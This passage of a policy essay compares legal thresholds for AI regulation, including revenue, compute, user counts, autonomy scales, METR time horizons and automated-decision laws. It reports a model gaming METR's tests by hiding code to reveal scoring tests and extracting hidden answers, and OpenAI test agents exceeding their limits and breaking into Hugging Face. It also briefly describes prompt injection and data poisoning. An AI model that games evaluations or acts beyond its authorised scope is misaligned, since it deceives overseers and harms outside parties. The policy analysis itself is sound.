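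The number of companies that meet the thresholds could grow considerably, because the revenue threshold rises with inflation but not with the size of the AI market. A software company that earns $600 million from AI and trains one model above 10^25 operations would owe the full set of duties, even if its model were far behind the best. Regular reviews could correct this if the agency has the power to change the thresholds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft's rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

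Part of the disagreement is about what "frontier" means. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, and accused them of wanting evaluators to police competitors that had not reached it. A $500 million threshold is far too low if the frontier consists of two companies, but a law meant to cover dangerous abilities also needs to include companies a year or so behind the leaders.

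Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to critics of the draft. Cimino listed four main criticisms, none of them about the compute line: the bill's effect on state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm needed to use that power, and whether the proposal took enough account of the summer's incidents. Anthropic had answered a similar charge a year earlier, when Sacks accused it of using regulation to harm start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

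### Three difficult cases

Three invented companies show how much depends on the choice of size measure.

- A laboratory has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue. It spends $2 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- An independent foreign developer publishes open-weight models. It earns $80 million a year, spends $300 million on research, and has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations.
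- A retailer earns $40 billion a year, almost none of it from AI. It spends $50 million on AI research and has trained a customer-service model with 10^24 operations.

| Test | Laboratory | Open-weight developer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million, with no other condition | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion research threshold | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
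| State laws | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The main weakness of revenue as a measure is that investors can pay for a very capable model years before customers do. During that time, the state laws wouldn't require the laboratory to have a safety framework. If it kept the model for its own use, it wouldn't even have to publish the basic report, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others.

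The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would be weaker still for a laboratory with little revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer itself. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post about the competing FRONTIER Act, points out that a laboratory below that threshold would therefore have no duties under the draft. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by giving every developer above 10^26 operations some reporting duties, whatever its revenue.

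The open-weight developer avoids the fuller duties under every test in the table. Its location doesn't exempt it from the state laws, which apply to any developer whose models people can use in the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Its low revenue leaves it with only the basic duties under those laws, and revenue is a particularly poor measure of a company's influence when it gives its models away. If a large e-commerce group bought the developer, the group's revenue would count and the developer would become "large", even though its model hadn't changed. Collecting a fine from a foreign company with no American assets could also be difficult.

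Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a rule for the biggest companies will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for regulating those other developers. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, because the newest risks would probably appear there first.

A revenue threshold covers companies like the retailer for no good reason. California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI considered generic developer-level thresholds, such as headcount, undesirable because they can cover a large company from another industry that trains a model just to explore the technology, yet miss a company with few employees that builds an influential and risky one.

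Adding a compute threshold deals with the first half of that objection. The retailer's model is below both 10^25 and 10^26, so neither the state laws nor Anthropic's framework covers it. As computing becomes cheaper, though, the retailer may train an unremarkable model above 10^26. The state laws would then treat the retailer as a large frontier developer because they count revenue from groceries and clothes, while Anthropic's framework would still not cover it.

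A compute threshold does less to address small companies with risky models. When a law requires a developer to meet both a compute condition and a size condition, adding the size condition can only exclude developers. The state laws reduce this effect by applying some duties based on compute alone, and Anthropic's framework does so by accepting high research spending in place of revenue. Neither approach imposes the fuller duties on a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

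### Number of users

A law can also measure how widely people use a model. This is different from the developer's size, since a small company's free model may have millions of users.

The EU AI Act includes user numbers among the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Reaching that number does not by itself put a model in the systemic-risk category. The annex also lists the number of registered end-users but sets no threshold for it.

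The argument for counting users is that a fault does more damage when more people depend on the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that serves hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies and handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page to trick the system into revealing private information, or plant malicious text in its training data to make it fail later. Either attack could cause widespread harm even if the model had no special ability to build weapons or break into networks.

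Registered users are an imperfect measure of this dependence. An email provider that builds a model into its service may count as one business user, even if 50 million people use the model through it. Ten thousand sole traders who each try the model once would meet the EU figure. Users of an open-weight model may never register with its developer, and one person can download a copy and run it for thousands of others.

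The bigger limitation is that a model has no customers before release, and its developer can only guess how many it will attract. A threshold based on users therefore cannot require protection against theft during training, or tests before release. It also would not have covered the then-unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach. Even a model with few users could cause a catastrophe, since a single person could use it to make a biological weapon. User numbers are more useful for duties that can begin as a product spreads, such as monitoring faults and keeping a service running when many businesses depend on it.

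## Can a law measure how independently a system acts?

Tests based on compute, capability or company size mostly leave out how a customer uses a model. A legislature may be more worried about a model that someone connects to a computer and leaves to work alone. An agent that deletes files or sends payments without asking can do harm before anybody notices, even if it runs on a modest model. A law could therefore base its threshold on autonomy, meaning how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving them. Researchers have published several scales of autonomy, but they don't all measure the same thing.

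### Three quantities behind one word

People use "autonomy" for at least three quantities.

- Task length is how long a task the system can finish without help.
- Permission is how much the operator lets the system do before it has to stop and ask.
- Reach is what the system's tools let it change, such as a draft document, a live database or a bank account.

An agent's permission to act without its user can vary separately from its reach, meaning what its tools let it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run all day with nobody watching, but it has almost no reach. Another agent may have a web browser and many other tools but ask its user for feedback before acting, so it has more reach and less permission.

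Only permission fits the definition of autonomy above. The distinction also affects who should have the legal duties, because a model's developer has the most influence over task length, the operator sets permissions, and whoever connects the tools determines reach.

### Five levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designs it to work without the user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

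| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and acts only with the user's approval | Plans and controls all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and takes over the agent's tasks at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
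| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | Approves or rejects actions and supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues apply all five levels to the same agent and request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user looks for sources while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages. At level 3, the agent plans the research and asks the user which subjects to explore further. At level 5, it finds the data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report. The model and tools are the same at every level, so they treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from capability.

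They also propose measuring it with what they call an assisted evaluation. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user, then adds more help in each round until the agent reaches a pass mark. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An agent is at level 3 if it completes 55% of the tasks alone, 70% when a user can approve its actions and 85% when the user also gives advice.

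This method would be hard to use in law because it partly measures capability. If the developer replaced the model with a better one that completed 80% of the tasks alone, the agent would move from level 3 to level 5 without any change in its permissions. The test does detect firm limits, since an agent that must wait for approval cannot finish the first round.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, could issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit its agent with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy, and the outside body would run its own tests before certifying that maximum. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and working environment. A new tool could invalidate it, so developers who update their agents every week would need a quick renewal process.

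### Four dimensions instead of one

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates an agent on four scales. Autonomy is its capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is its power to affect its surroundings, which is close to what this section calls reach. Goal complexity is how difficult a plan it can carry out, and generality is the range of subjects it can handle.

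| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Can only observe | No goal | Cannot do any task |
| 1 | Does one task automatically, with direct oversight of the rest | Limited effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Moderate effects in a simulation, or limited effects through people | One goal that takes a complex series of actions | Closely related tasks |
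| 3 | Does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions | Full control of a simulation, moderate effects through people, or limited physical effects | A complex goal divided into simple subgoals | Several different fields |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Very large effects through people, or moderate physical effects | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most fields of human thought |
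| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Very large physical effects | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

Their examples show why a threshold based on autonomy alone would work badly. They put AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at level 3 for autonomy, the same level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that could operate a computer. A law covering every system at level 3 would therefore include a program whose only effect is to win or lose a game. The efficacy scale separates the two, with AlphaGo at level 1 and Claude at level 3.

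The efficacy scale also has no category for digital environments where a system acts directly on real data. It divides environments into simulations, settings where the system can affect the world only through people, and the physical world. An agent that deletes a company's customer database fits none of these, because the data is real, no person carries out the deletion and no physical object moves. Many of the agents a law would target work in such environments.

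Other scales use the same numbers with different meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues apply these words to the user instead of the AI, and in the opposite order. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) uses another five-level scale, numbered 0 to 4. A statute that referred to "level 3 autonomy" would have to specify the scale and reproduce its wording.

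### One coding agent at two settings

Suppose a software company uses an agent that can read files, edit code and run commands. On the cautious setting, a programmer decides each step and must approve every file change and command. On the free setting, the programmer describes a fault and goes home, and overnight the agent finds the cause, edits the code, tests it and updates the live software. It stops only if it needs a password or is about to delete data.

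| Measure | Cautious setting | Free setting |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' level | 1 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy | 2 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy | 2 | About 3 |
| Goal complexity and generality | Same | Same |
| Training compute | Same | Same |

These ratings involve some judgement, but the gap between the two settings is large. A law that applied from Feng and colleagues' level 4 upward would cover the agent at night and exempt it the next morning, when the programmer switched the approvals back on. The model's developer might not know about either change.

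### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the "50% time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve has this form:

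P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks.

The horizon's hours describe how difficult a task is for a person. They don't show how long an agent can work unattended, and METR warns against reading them that way. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't measure an agent's permissions or reach, so the coding agent in the example would have the same horizon at both settings.

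### The time horizon as a legal threshold

A legislature could still use the horizon as a capability threshold, for example by covering every model with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, on the theory that models able to finish long tasks alone need closer supervision. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

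| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Covered at 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

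The usual method counts a task as failed if the model cheated. This is sensible for research, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But if a law used this method, a model that broke the rules more often would get a lower time horizon and might escape the law's duties, even though a tendency to get around restrictions is a reason for more supervision.

METR also has too few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. Six attempts at each give 30 results, but these are much less informative than 30 independent results because an agent often succeeds or fails at the same task every time. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Estimates below 16 hours can also be very uncertain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example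 of Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Changes in METR's method could also move a model across a legal threshold. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January when it adopted a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake. The new January estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring for research, but a shift within those intervals could still change a company's duties if they depend on one number.

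Even a good measurement would need frequent updates. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025, when horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the best models would have taken about 22 months to reach 16 hours, but METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more after about 13 months. Forecasting is harder still because the same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

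METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, came out on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that are much longer and more open-ended. Models kept improving quickly on some tasks but were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks should help with the shortage at the top of the scale, but scores for open-ended work depend more on the assessor's opinion, so they are harder to defend in a legal dispute.

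Critics question whether the horizon describes real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR based its human times on a small, biased sample. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. This is a strong objection to using the horizon to predict which jobs AI will replace. It matters less for a law about hacking, because it is easy to check whether a system has broken into a computer.

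A regulator would also need more independence than METR had. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had the right to review and approve the June report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What a rule on intended autonomy would have missed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test went beyond it and broke into Hugging Face, a real company. Before the attack, a rule based on how much autonomy OpenAI meant to give them could have produced two different answers.

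A rule based only on permission would probably have covered the agents. Automated tests often run without a person approving each action, which corresponds to level 4 or 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. But the rule would also cover many harmless experiments.

A more careful rule would take account of where the agents were supposed to act. Feng and colleagues accept that level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment that keeps their actions from affecting the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn against full autonomy but make an exception for systems that are wholly contained, well aligned and limited in what they can do. Under a rule that exempted contained tests, a developer could have claimed the exemption by pointing to the intended limits of its test, even though the agents reached another company's computers.

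To deal with this, a law would have to require evidence that the limits work, including when an agent tries to get past them. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

The gap between the models suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour. However, OpenAI designed the test and reported the result for its own product, and a score of zero doesn't prove that the behaviour never happens. If a tester saw no failures in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 3%. None of the autonomy scales above includes a model's tendency to exceed its limits, which this test measures.

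### The case for an autonomy threshold

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest published case for a threshold based on autonomy. All four worked at Hugging Face when they wrote it, more than a year before the break-in. They argue that risks to people increase as users give up control, because errors build up over many steps and actions that are safe separately can combine to cause harm. For instance, an agent with access to private messages and a social media account could publish the messages before its user noticed.

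Mitchell and colleagues use their own scale, which ranks systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, it chooses between paths, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues set their limit at this level because developers at the lower levels still control which code the agent can use and can block dangerous actions in advance. An agent that writes its own code may create an unforeseen security breach.

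Mitchell and colleagues support human control with an example from 1980, when US computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. They accept that partly autonomous agents can be useful, but find no clear benefit in full autonomy. Its supporters reply that it could help scientists understand human intelligence, or that it is necessary for artificial general intelligence, which could help solve problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

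The line Mitchell and colleagues draw would be hard to write into law. Ordinary coding agents write and run new code all the time, so a literal reading of the scale's top level would include the agent at the cautious setting above. Elsewhere they describe full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". With that condition, hardly any developer would admit that its product qualified, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have qualified only once they had left the test.

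Practical arguments also support a lower threshold. It could cover a small model that a compute threshold misses, if someone gives that model the power to act alone. An operator could often avoid the duties by adding a human check, which is the result the law is meant to achieve. Regulators could also match supervision to a system's level of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic reviews for agents with restricted autonomy, and continuous monitoring and a means of override for agents with high autonomy.

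### The case against

The main objection is that a model's autonomy depends on how it is used. A company that trains a model in January cannot know that a customer will connect it to payment software in June and turn off the approvals. A developer therefore cannot use an autonomy threshold to determine whether it must protect the model from theft during training or test it before release. Such a threshold is better suited to duties on the operator, such as keeping activity logs, limiting what the agent can spend and making sure somebody can stop it.

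A legislature could try to avoid the problem by judging a product by the highest level of autonomy it allows, whichever setting the customer chooses. This could work for a finished agent, because its developer knows the settings. It fails for a model that a company sells to other software developers or releases for download, because a customer can write a program that feeds the model's output back into it without human input. Almost every capable language model would then count as fully autonomous.

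An approval requirement is also easy to meet without real oversight. Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve actions without reading them. If an agent asks for approval 300 times in an eight-hour day, a user who does nothing else has 96 seconds for each request. The agent would still qualify for a low level. Feng and colleagues also let the "user" be another AI, so an agent could be at level 4 on their scale with a second agent approving its actions. A law would have to require a human approver with enough time and information to refuse.

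The levels can also exaggerate differences in risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that can do so only after a user clicks to approve. If the user always clicks, the two agents are about equally risky, but a threshold at level 5 would cover only the first. What an agent can access and do often matters more than its level. A level 5 agent that sorts holiday photographs poses far less risk than a level 3 agent that can move money or read medical records.

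### Autonomy in existing law

None of the AI laws in force compared in earlier sections uses a level of autonomy to decide which models or systems it covers. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but sets no minimum beyond some independence from human involvement. A coding agent that often checks with its user and one that acts without checking therefore both count as AI systems. The European Commission also considers autonomy as one factor when it designates a model as having systemic risk, but no specific level is required. Rules on automated decisions about people do depend on human involvement, but they cover only a type of decision, not independent action in general.

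The main precedent is the 0-to-5 scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers that regulators of self-driving cars have typically used. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control. At level 4, under specified conditions, the car needs no help from a driver. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' levels for agents inside companies, cites the driving scale as evidence that regulation can be based on levels of automation.

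Autonomy is easier to measure in cars than in general-purpose agents, because a car has one main task and its manufacturer designs the controls, sensors and software together. A regulator can specify the roads and weather in which the car may drive itself, and test it there. A general-purpose agent may do tasks as different as writing a letter and managing a server, using tools that its developer has never seen.

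## When does an AI's part in a decision bring it under the law?

Many laws already regulate automated decisions about people. They apply when the decision matters enough, as when a lender refuses a loan or an employer dismisses a worker, and the system plays a large enough part in it. They don't cover bank software that picks which advert a customer sees, because that decision is too minor, or software that only corrects the spelling in a letter refusing a mortgage, because it has no real part in the decision. The amount of compute used to train the system doesn't affect whether these laws apply.

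### Which decisions matter enough

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, describes these decisions in general terms. Article 22 covers those that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. American laws more often list subjects. The rules that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and health care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, adds insurance and essential government services. It also covers decisions to charge someone a higher price if that is likely to keep them from getting the service.

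Colorado excludes advertising, search, content moderation, fraud prevention and money-laundering controls. Legislators probably excluded fraud systems to keep fraudsters from learning how the systems work. The reason can't be that these systems have little effect on people, since a mistaken fraud alert can lead a bank to close someone's account.

### How much weight is enough

Lawmakers disagree more about the system's weight in the decision. The table compares five wordings.

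| Law | Weight the system must have | Does human review take the system outside the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is "based solely on automated processing" | Yes, if the review is real |
| California's privacy rules | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, if the reviewer meets three conditions |
| New York City's hiring law | The output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules them | Only if the output no longer has that weight |
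| California's SB 947, on discipline and dismissal | The employer relies on the output "solely" or "primarily" | No, because review is itself one of the duties |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | No |

Read literally, "solely" would let a company escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". European data protection authorities therefore discount token reviews, and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the definition in California's privacy rules, the reviewer must similarly know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that wording.

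Colorado's wording is much broader. An output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law exempts tools used only to summarise, organise or translate information for a human reviewer.

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. Coverage depends on what the recruiter does with the score.

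| Use of the score | GDPR | California privacy rules | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below 50 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiter sees only the score and nearly always follows it | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiter reads each application and treats the score as one of several equal factors | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the score affects the outcome |
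| Software gives no score and only summarises applications | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The software is identical in the first three rows. An employer in California can fall outside the state's privacy rules by giving a recruiter more time and authority, which protects applicants if the recruiter uses that time and authority. In Colorado, the same change would not remove the employer's duties.

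Colorado treats human review as a remedy. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain the software's role. A rejected applicant can ask to correct wrong data and can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. The "commercially reasonable" limit could weaken the right to review considerably, because an employer with 10,000 rejected applicants may argue that reviewing them all would cost too much.

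This law replaces Colorado's 2024 act, which regulated "high-risk" AI systems and required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. According to Byte Back (2026), critics objected to the 2024 act's broad scope, its burden on businesses and the uncertainty over how to comply, and the new law drops the discrimination duties. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act in April. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

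### When a score is the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another uses it to accept or refuse a customer. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on which company makes the decision in such cases, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21).

SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. A lender received a poor score for a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, and then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her information about her data and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

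The Court of Justice disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also had to affect the person significantly, and the court found that it did because the German court that referred the case had established that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when its customer "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

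The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic of an automated decision, and the bank could not do so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Article 22 bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person gives explicit consent. The German court had serious doubts about whether the German provision on credit scoring was a valid authorisation, and the Court of Justice left that question to the German court.

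The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the score and the customer, but it doesn't specify how strongly a bank must rely on the score for the score to count as a decision. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores plainly draws strongly on the scores, but one that refuses 60 might not. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank but not at another, and the agency may not know which kind of bank it is supplying.

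### California's law on dismissal

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output. The employer cannot use an output that this person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

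An employee who loses a job this way must receive a written notice of the system's role and can ask for a description of the personal data it used. If someone shows in a legal dispute that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This matters because the employer usually holds all the evidence about how a manager reached a decision. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but they can also seek punitive damages in court.

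The statute defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* criticized a 2025 version of the bill for the same omission. Corroboration may also be a weak check, because the reviewer can use the same data that produced the output. If a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker for scanning too few parcels, a manager who opens the scanner's log will find the same low number, even if the scanner was faulty.

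The 2025 bill, which Newsom vetoed, would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). HR Dive quotes his objection that it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the narrower version too, citing compliance costs and possible penalties.

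California law already uses a much broader definition, but only for an inventory of the state government's own systems. The definition, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 947, includes any system that helps a person make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Such a low threshold suits an inventory because having a system listed places little burden on an agency.

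### The EU's high-risk list

Under the EU AI Act, a system's classification depends first on the purpose its provider intends. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are quite specific. Under essential services, for example, the list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. The Act separately covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as many medical devices.

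Because the test depends on intended purpose, a provider can apply it before selling the system. It doesn't have to know how much weight each customer will give the output. But the list would include many harmless tools, so Article 6 of the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must do at least one of the following:

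- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improve work that a person has already completed, such as the language of a finished report
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing files

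The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work, finances, health or behaviour. The applicant-scoring software in the earlier example would therefore be high-risk in all three rows where it produces a score, even if the recruiter gives the score little weight. A program that only translated the applications would probably be exempt.

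The profiling rule stops providers from using a common evasion, which is to describe a ranking tool as mere preparation for a human decision. It also covers some tools that have very little influence on the decision. Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but they must document their reasons before putting the system on the market and show them to regulators on request.

Most duties for high-risk systems have not started. The original date for the Annex III uses was August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July moved it to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Until then, a European applicant rejected by an algorithm has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

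### New York City's hiring law

New York City offers the best evidence of what happens when the users of a system judge for themselves how much it influences their decisions. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" without a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

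Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find this information. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
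|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The others did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, some may have emailed their notices to applicants, and some may have decided that their tool wasn't covered. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

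The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer uses its score or ranking with no other factors, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions based on other factors. Two employers can use the same tool and have different duties because of how they describe their hiring process. An outsider can't see how much weight an employer gives the tool, so a missing audit might mean that the employer broke the law or that it had no duty to publish one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that showed they were complying, but could not calculate what share of the covered employers had complied.

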